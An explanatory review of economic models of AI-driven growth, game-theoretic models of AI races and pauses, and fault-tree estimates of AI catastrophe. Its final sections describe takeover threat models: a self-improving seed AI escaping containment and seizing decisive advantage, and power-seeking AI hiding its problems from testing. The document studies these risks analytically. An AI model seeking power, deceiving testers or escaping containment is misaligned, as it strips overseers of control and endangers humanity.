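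In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised by how early growth accelerated. At the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year somewhere between 50% and 70% automation.

They then tried to slow the model down with three optional add-ons:

- Research spillovers. Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so the planner acts as if research were a tenth as productive as it is.
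- Uncertainty. The planner starts with even odds that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and learns the truth only as training runs get larger.
- Displaced workers never move to other tasks.

With all three switched on, growth still reaches 12% a year at 40% automation, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive around full automation.

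The default run also gives results that nobody at Epoch believes. The world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, more than a hundred times the roughly $200 billion that Epoch estimated for major AI companies in 2024. It spends this much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward is worth a huge upfront cost. Adding spillovers and uncertainty still leaves first-year investment at 15% of world output, down from 24%.

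Potlogea and Ho take the discrepancy as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation seems more likely to me. The planner's heavy spending depends on the assumption that enough computing power will eventually automate everything, and an investor who doubted that would invest less. Epoch AI's guide to the model describes its results as conditional forecasts, more useful for their general pattern than for their numbers. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best path, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a strange result persists.

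### GATE's limits

Epoch lists many omissions, and they don't all bias the results in the same direction.

| What GATE leaves out | Likely effect on its forecasts |
|---|---|
| Technological progress outside AI, including progress made by AI | Growth too slow |
| Rapid software improvement without rapid economic growth | AI progress too slow |
| Robots and other equipment for physical work | Automation too cheap |
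| Shortages of training data | Automation too early |
| Time that businesses take to adopt AI | Growth too early |
| Market power, which could lead companies to hold back AI labour | Growth too fast |
| New tasks for people | Full automation too easy |

The second row means GATE can't properly represent the software intelligence explosion that Davidson and Houlden modelled. Potlogea and Ho say that in GATE, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by about 1,000% in the same year.

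In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model but objected to its fixed ρ. AI that begins by helping experienced professionals may later supervise or replace them, so how much people and AI complement each other will probably change during the simulation. Golub also pointed out that AI research can cause harm that its developers don't bear, including political instability and loss of control over weapons and biohazards. GATE's spillover add-on includes only the benefits to others, so it can show underinvestment in AI but not overinvestment.

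### Why full automation could make growth explode

In ordinary growth models, higher output pays for more machines but not for more people, so labour becomes scarce relative to machines and restrains growth. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the automation of tasks in both production and research. They emphasised that bottlenecks could limit AI's effect, but showed that growth could become explosive if AI automated all of these tasks.

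A simplified version shows why. Once machines do all the work, output is Y = A·K, where K now includes AI. If a fixed share of output goes into new machines and A never changes, the economy grows exponentially at a steady rate. Now let another fixed share pay for automated research, so that A follows Jones's equation with spending in place of researchers. If machines don't wear out, output eventually follows the basic growth equation with

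e = λ/(1 + β)

This is positive however quickly ideas get harder to find. A software-only loop needs r (λ/β) to exceed 1. The economy-wide loop has no such threshold, because output buys more machines as well as more ideas. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, with an exponent of μ, growth explodes only if r exceeds μ, which is still a much weaker condition than r > 1 because μ is less than 1. GATE allows values of μ up to 0.3 and uses zero by default.

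Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the wider debate in 2023. Their central point, as Potlogea and Ho summarise it, is that investment can increase the number of AI workers much faster than births can increase the number of human ones. If returns to scale are increasing, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output, growth accelerates. Even with constant returns, the AI workforce might grow fast enough to push economic growth past 30% a year. GATE relies on this second mechanism. Because its A is constant, growth levels off after full automation.

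### How the remaining tasks hold output back

These results require machines to do everything. A CES formula shows how much difference the last tasks can make. Suppose all tasks have equal weight and start at the same level, and AI multiplies the output of 90% of them by x. Total output, which starts at 1, becomes

Y = [0.9·x^ρ + 0.1]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. As the automated tasks become nearly free and x grows without limit, the first term vanishes and output approaches 0.1^(−1), or 10. If σ is 0.3, ρ is about −2.33 and output approaches only 2.7.

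| Output of the automated 90% | Total output, σ = 0.3 | Total output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| No limit | 2.7 | 10 |
| No limit, and everyone moves to the other 10% | 27 | 100 |

At the lower elasticity, almost all the gain comes from the first tenfold increase, and further improving AI on the same tasks adds very little output. Moving people to the remaining tasks raises output tenfold in both columns, so the assumption about displaced workers matters more here than the choice between these two elasticities.

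Charles Jones calls the remaining tasks weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. History gives the argument some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that also brought electricity, engines and antibiotics.

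In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same reasoning to today's economy, with an elasticity of 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so making all of it free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1%. They put cognitive work at a third of output, and if AI did all of it infinitely well, output would rise by just under a fifth. Neither figure includes what displaced workers could produce elsewhere.

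Their full model lets AI automate more tasks over time, including research tasks. They run it with two rates of machine improvement. In the first, machines get better at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in US private business since 1950. Incomes are 13% above their old trend in 2060, and growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

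Weak links delay even that explosion. In the second case, growth starts at 4.2% a year and the feedback is roughly equivalent to an e of 1.06. With those values, the basic growth equation reaches infinity after 23 years, but the full model takes about 40.

These forecasts depend on using ChatGPT to measure how much of the economy machines had already automated. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list tasks in each industry and estimate when automation reached them, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound for the gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also label the draft preliminary.

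Critics mostly object to the timing. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, and quotes an earlier draft in which AI raised output by only 4% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will arrive sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

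The two models are more alike than their forecasts. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do everything, and GATE also has weak links. Suppose again that unlimited digital workers take over 30% of tasks, people move to the rest and ordinary capital stays fixed. In GATE's equations, output rises by 80%. Lowering the elasticity from 0.61 to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 cuts the gain to 39%. Over five years, those gains would add about 12 and 7 percentage points to annual growth, but over thirty years they would add only about 2 and 1, so at this stage the speed of automation matters more than the elasticity.

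Weak links don't delay harm in the same way. Jones notes that an AI superhuman only at software could still help someone attack the financial system, because breaking one link can break the chain.

### Slow adoption and signs in the data

Businesses may also take a long time to use what AI can already do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and getting those products adopted. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations have to change their rules and ways of working, and high-stakes uses need extra caution. Factory owners likewise took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it.

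Productivity can look worse at first when companies adopt a new general-purpose technology. They spend heavily on training and reorganisation, which official statistics largely miss, and the measured gains come later. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on this "productivity J-curve".

In GATE, slow adoption would weaken the feedback loop as well as delay the benefits of AI, because customers' spending helps pay for the next round of chips. Slow adoption is a weaker objection to models of AI research, because an AI company can use its own systems without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt them, and investors can fund the company before most customers arrive.

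In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for signs of an approaching growth explosion in economic data, such as whether productivity growth is speeding up and whether capital's share of income is rising. Most came out negative, and the trends that did point towards an explosion implied that it was about a century away or more. These tests could warn of a slow acceleration but might miss a fast one, since AI could take over many tasks within a few years of the last measurement. Capital's share may also be a poor signal. In Jones and Tonetti's figures it rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, but their model includes cases in which growth explodes while the share stays near 36%.

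### Wages and labour's share of income

Wages can rise while labour's share of output falls, as long as output per worker grows fast enough. Pay per worker equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output. If that share falls from 60% to 40% while output per worker doubles, pay rises by a third.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this is the usual case today. They show that wages in a competitive economy are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so more automation should raise wages in all twelve. They also estimate that labour's falling share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

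*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result under particular conditions. In its model, AI reduces labour's share of income whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds 1, but lowers wages only if the elasticity is considerably higher. Between the two thresholds, wages rise more slowly than output. We can't tell from either result what happens when AI can do every job, since evidence from economies that still need workers is of little use for predicting an economy without that need.

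*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models that later stage, in which AI can do all economically valuable work and the only constraint is the supply of computing power. It separates bottleneck work, which growth can't continue without, from supplementary work. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of the work people now do for a living could turn out to be supplementary, and that people could keep doing it.

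In the long run, output in this model is a sum of what computing power produces and what people produce. In simplified form,

Y = v·(Q + q·L)

Q is the stock of computing power, q is the amount needed to reproduce one person's work, L is the number of workers and v is the output from each unit of computing power. The wage is v·q, the value of the computing power that a worker saves, and it stays the same as Q grows. If Q is nine times q·L, the computing power needed to reproduce the whole workforce, labour receives 10% of income. At 999 times, it receives 0.1%.

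So labour's share of income approaches zero, but wages do not. Workers could end up better or worse off than today, depending on v·q, which nobody can yet estimate, and on whether they own any of the computing power. In GATE, the model is built so that a household shares in all the returns. In a real economy, someone with no assets would live on a wage that had stopped growing while total income kept rising.

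Physical work could delay this outcome. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds tasks that take far more computing power to automate because they need a body. In its example, labour's share stays near one half long after AI has taken over cognitive work, then reaches zero by year 100. The delay is that long mainly because of the assumption that computing power grows by only 22% a year. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate in Kwa's model, the same growth in computing power would take about 21 years instead of 100. Labour would keep a positive share permanently only if some physical tasks could never be automated, or if computing power stopped growing.

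In Jones and Tonetti's model, a small change to the last few tasks reverses who receives the income. Capital's share of income rises to 100% if machines eventually do everything, but falls to zero if 3% of tasks always need people and those tasks are essential. In the second case, machines become so plentiful that their owners earn almost nothing from them, and nearly all income goes to the people doing the remaining work, although growth slows to about 0.5% a year. People can also keep some work permanently in Restrepo's model, but they don't have the same bargaining power because the economy can grow without that work.

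## Modelling rivalry between developers and states

The growth models described so far leave out rivalry, because investment in them follows fixed rules or, in GATE, a single planner's decisions. Real developers and governments choose their pace partly by guessing what competitors will do. To model such choices with game theory, the modeller gives each player a set of options and a payoff for every combination of choices, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

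A simulation of several countries is a game only if each country considers what the others might do. In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), five countries instead follow fixed rules, such as raising investment when their market share is below 10%. The United States became dominant in all ten runs and Germany in seven. Since every country follows the same rules, those differences come from the starting values and chance. The program also counted minus 16 runs without a dominant country, which the paper attributes to a bug.

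### A race to build the first AI

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

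A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The letter e stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Its expected payoff is

U = P(win)·s + P(lose)·(1 − e)·s′

where s′ is the safety level of the rival that wins if it loses.

The equilibrium is easiest to derive when no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

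- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)·s, or e·s, so the team gains ε·e·s/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail. This costs ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ/(e·n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Doubling the number of teams or their enmity therefore halves safety. A high μ makes the race safer, because differences in capability then matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting corners.

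When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses safety s = c/(e·n − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader sets its safety at the gap divided by e, just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. The table shows the chance of disaster with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
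|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Giving teams more information about their own and their rivals' capabilities raises the risk, or at best leaves it about the same. A team without this information prepares for an average race, but one that knows it is weak takes more risks, as does a leader that sees a rival close behind.

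In some cases, though, more information makes the race safer. If μ and enmity are both 0.5, two teams with full information have a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 78% if each knows only its own capability. Extra teams can also make the race safer. With μ at 8, enmity at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.2% with two teams and 0.1% with five, since the best of five is probably capable enough not to take risks.

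### Two countries that prefer caution but race

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives an example in which two countries each choose to pause AI development or race. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4. If both make the same choice, each expects half the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

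A country that races alone therefore expects a payoff of 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The other payoffs are calculated in the same way, with country A's listed first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6), and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, although both would have preferred the 2.5 from a mutual pause.

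Changing the payoffs can remove the dilemma. If racing alone carried a 35% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%, its payoff would be 2.45, and neither country would want to break a mutual pause. But each would still race if it expected the other to, so they would need to trust each other. Lowering the value of sole control would help more. If it were worth 1.9 instead of 4, pausing would be better for each country, whatever the other did.

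Verification can also work, by making a country that cheats less likely to get the 3.2. Suppose the countries agree to pause, and one that is caught cheating in time faces a renewed race worth 1.0. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating is worth 1.0·q + 3.2·(1 − q). This falls below the 2.5 from keeping to the pause once q exceeds 32%, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss two violations in three. At that threshold, a government that misjudged its interests and cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, which is a good reason to want better inspection than deterrence requires.

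### Whether fear of disaster can stop a race

Modellers disagree about whether a large enough danger would make countries stop racing. The answer depends largely on whether a country can reduce the danger by holding back while its rival races.

In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, it can't. The first country to build human-level AI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost D for the added danger. A cautious country beats an accelerating one with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

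(0.5 − x)·(A − B) > D

Mutual caution is stable if D is larger than this, but mutual acceleration is stable however large D is, because a country whose rival accelerates suffers D whatever it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar "cancellation effect", in which the shared loss from ruin does not affect the comparison between leading and following.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a country that pauses and still wins prevents the disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster costs C, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing one. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, at the lower of the paper's two uncertainty settings, their formulas give these results:

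- If C is below 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

A large lead can also make the leader pause while the other country races to overtake it. This happens for C between about 1.4 and 3.6 if the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice.

The third result for equal countries depends on the fact that, in the model, a country that pauses still beats an equally capable racing rival 18% of the time. "Pausing" here must therefore mean developing carefully, since a country that truly stopped would have no such chance. Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive. But in their equations somebody always wins, and the uncertainty parameter also shrinks the advantage from racing, so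 this finding follows largely from the model's assumptions.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident the other would too. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing also makes war and loss of control more likely, so states that put survival first should want to avoid racing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a series of games could create conditions for cooperation. These arguments depend on governments taking the danger seriously. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, open letters and new safety institutes as signs that governments increasingly do, but this evidence doesn't show how much military advantage a government would give up to avoid a disaster.

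### Races with repeated choices

Developers choose their pace repeatedly, and they may copy whatever works instead of calculating an equilibrium. Han and colleagues model this with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe teams work faster and avoid the cost of precautions. Teams share the round's market income in proportion to their speed, but a team caught being unsafe gets nothing.

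Suppose two teams share an income of 4 each round in proportion to their speed, precautions cost 1, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. If both teams are safe, each earns 1. If one becomes unsafe, it earns 2.4 when nobody finds out and nothing when someone does, so switching is unprofitable once the chance of discovery exceeds 58%. The team that finishes first also wins a prize, which matters more in a short race because the teams collect income for fewer rounds. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains that the chance of a disaster afterwards rises with the number of times the winner skipped precautions.

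Robert Trager and colleagues added safety knowledge and uncertainty about who is ahead to models of these races. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two of their models. In the first, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, rivals race to use a risky technology but can learn more by waiting. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager used the second to study how incomplete information about capabilities affects investment in safety. Gan adds that they also studied how risk depends on how decisive the race is.

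Fudenberg and Koh's own model has two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous a race would be:

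- If λ is below (1 − g)·(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)·α, restraint and racing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)·α, restraint is an equilibrium and an all-out race is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up little growth by keeping to the safe pace. Firms find it hardest to keep to that pace when the danger is real but small.

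In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a lead before its rival reacts. The longer the delay, the more attractive cheating becomes. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite because the teams in their model choose only once and can't react to what they later learn about each other. Since real developers can react, the newer result seems the better guide for an agreement that lasts years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, as METR has done, could shorten the delay before a rival reacts.

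*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much risk comes from competition between companies. In its model, three companies race from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts. Each wants the commercial prize for arriving early but considers only a third of the danger its speed creates.

| | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
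| One adopts the pace of the best common rule | not given | 57% |
| All three follow the best common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies race | 15 months | 81% |

In Gan's model, when one company slows down, the other two cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 35%, so one company slowing down alone achieves about a quarter of what a rule that applied to all three would. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

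The 18 months and 75% are inputs from an AI Futures Project example, and Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore can't show that companies race this hard. If the risk at full speed were 25%, a common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals could restrain each other without an agreement. A state can't safely let a rival build vastly more powerful AI, whether or not the rival would keep control of it, so it would disable the project first. If both sides expect this, neither should try. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM would be stable only if each side could see what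 the other was building and sabotage it.

The argument for MAIM is mostly in prose, but the payoffs from Gan's two-country example help show what it requires. Suppose A discovers that B is racing. Sabotage would restore the mutual pause, worth 2.5 to each country, unless it started a war, worth 0. A could instead race too, which is worth 1.0. Sabotage is the better response only if the chance of war is below 60%.

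But if there were no chance of war, B would lose nothing by trying. It would get 3.2 if A missed the project and the same 2.5 as before if A stopped it. With a 20% chance of war, the threat deters B only if A would detect and stop the project at least 58% of the time. The threat therefore works only if sabotage could leave B worse off than not trying, through the risk of war or the loss of expensive data centres. But a greater risk of war also makes A less willing to act.

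Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence risks military escalation. They add that if AI projects become hard to sabotage covertly, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. In the example, losing the option of covert sabotage would raise the chance of war and could make the threat of strikes too dangerous to carry out.

### How long an agreed pause can last

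In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long the two countries could sustain a negotiated pause. The follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to absorb, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover a secret project and respond.

The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. A secret project would catch up in 8.6 months if it began one year into the pause and in 5.7 months if it began two years in.

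A shorter window requires more monitoring. If inspectors would discover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of doing so within w months is 1 − e^(−m·w), where e is now the mathematical constant. Reaching the 32% needed for deterrence takes

m·w ≥ 0.383

Each unit of m lowers a country's payoff by 27. A mutual pause gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The window must therefore be at least 6.9 months, and it falls below that after 18.9 months of pausing.

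Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If the countries also verify that they are doing equal safety research, the limit is 25.5 months. These limits are all much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. A longer pause would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips, because growth in computing power shortens the time an agreement can last.

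The calculation assumes that overtaking a paused leader is enough to win. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches expert-level AI first. If only the final result mattered, cheating would gain the follower nothing. The monitoring cost is illustrative and leaves out the risk that inspections could expose military secrets.

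### Assumed payoffs and missing players

Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, yet cutting the value of control from 4 to 1.9 turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both countries pause. Abraham and colleagues defend simple models as a neutral way for policymakers to distinguish dangers caused by the technology from those caused by incentives, which cooperation might fix. That is a fair defence of using a model to find out which quantities matter, but it doesn't justify treating a figure such as 18.9 months as a forecast.

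Developers' public behaviour reveals little about their true payoffs. The heads of several rival companies supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, but players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a race. Slowing down without its rivals would be better evidence that a company doesn't see itself as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small example.

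Most of these models also treat a country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies' choices. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections can push leaders towards policies that harm the country in the long run, but they argue that each added complication makes a model harder to understand, and that two players are a reasonable simplification while so few countries have the necessary computing power and talent.

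AI systems are almost never players in these models. They appear as a probability of disaster that depends on human choices, so they can't bargain with one side or hide their abilities from inspectors. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play companies in a race game and follow more extreme policies than people do. But they play for a prize the researchers chose, rather than pursuing aims of their own.

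## Estimating the probability of catastrophe step by step

Race models need a probability of disaster but usually take it as given. To estimate it, an analyst can list the conditions the disaster would require, give each a probability and combine the probabilities. Nuclear engineers have long done this with event trees, which branch forward from a first event to what might follow, and fault trees, which work back from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

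Logic gates connect the parts of a fault tree. Under an AND gate every condition must hold, so the probabilities multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A)·P(B given A)

The second factor is a conditional probability, the chance of B once A is known to be true. Under an OR gate one condition is enough. If the conditions are independent,

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A)]·[1 − P(B)]

Two independent conditions with a 50% chance each give 25% under an AND gate and 75% under an OR gate.

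### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for one kind of disaster. People build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, and it does so repeatedly until it becomes a superintelligence. The superintelligence then gains a decisive advantage over humanity and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

The tree turns these five steps into six conditions joined by AND gates, so this catastrophe happens only if all six hold. Three concern the AI's power: self-improvement to superintelligence must be possible, somebody must build the seed AI, and containment must fail. The other three concern its behaviour: humans must fail to give it safe goals, it must not make its own goals safe, and it must not be deterred.

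Lower down, OR gates list the ways each condition could arise. For example, the seed AI could have a new design or be an emulation of a human brain. It could lack safe goals because nobody tried to build them in, the theory was wrong, the code had errors or an adversary interfered.

Barrett and Baum add measures that could reduce risk, such as review boards for dangerous research, more safety research and restrictions built into the AI. Arrows run from each measure to the conditions it affects, and each arrow can have a different strength. For example, a review board might stop a large dedicated project but miss an AI that emerges from existing networks. To evaluate a measure, an analyst would calculate the probability of catastrophe with and without it.

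How much a measure lowers the probability of catastrophe depends on which part of the model it affects. Halving the probability of one of the six main conditions halves the probability of catastrophe, if the others stay the same. Closing one route under an OR gate has a smaller effect. For example, if there are three independent routes to a seed AI, each with a 30% chance, the chance that somebody builds one is 66%, and closing one route lowers it only to 51%.

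Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought rigorous ones would need much more research. They were also unsure whether some gates should be AND or OR. For example, four kinds of safety measure could go into the seed AI, and nobody knew whether one would be enough or all four were necessary. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is about 6% if one success is enough and about 94% if all four must succeed. Barrett and Baum label such gates "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each version a probability. Their text also describes the containment gate as an OR in one sentence and an AND in the next.

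### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) assigns probabilities to a simpler chain of premises. It concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it would gain from having power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

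| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | Final result if this factor alone rises 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 5.8% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 6.4% |
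| Some deployed AI seeks power and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 5.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% (capped at 100%) |

Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release, unless the AI hides them. He gave the fourth a 35% chance of being false largely because he expected smaller accidents first, which could prompt people to act. He was uncertain about the fifth because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from humanity losing control.

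Carlsmith considers it nearly certain that losing control would be a catastrophe (his sixth premise), whereas Barrett and Baum assume for the sake of analysis that it is not one in itself. Probabilities from the two trees would therefore not be comparable, even if both trees included them.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, without saying in the report which premises' probabilities had changed. Setting the first two to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged would give 9.9%. The 65% for the first premise now looks low, because the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect automated coding around 2030 or earlier.

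Small changes to every factor have a large combined effect. Raising each by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives a result of 12.7%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind.

This compounding could make fairly modest disagreements about each step look enormous in the final estimate. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. On a six-step chain, somebody would arrive at about 20% by giving every step 76%, and at about 0.12% by giving every step 33%.

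### When the steps depend on each other

Premises don't have to be independent for a forecaster to multiply their conditional probabilities, but the forecaster has to imagine learning that each premise is true and revise the probabilities of the later ones accordingly, which is difficult.

Suppose alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals people intend, is equally likely to be hard or easy. Suppose also that Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 60%, 85% and 60% if it is hard, and 20%, 45% and 20% if it is easy. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, the same as in the table. A forecaster who multiplies these averages by the probabilities of the other premises gets 5.1% for the whole chain.

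The correct answer in this example is 8.0%. If the third premise is true, there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard, so the probability of the fourth premise should rise to 75%. If the fourth is also true, the probability of the fifth should rise to 54%. Carlsmith did try to update in this way, and writes that the fourth premise becomes much more likely once the second and third are true, but nobody can check whether the update was large enough.

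The same problem affects models that count defences instead of dangers. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments could ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI could have goals that spare humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four to fail, as in the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, where the holes in every layer must line up.

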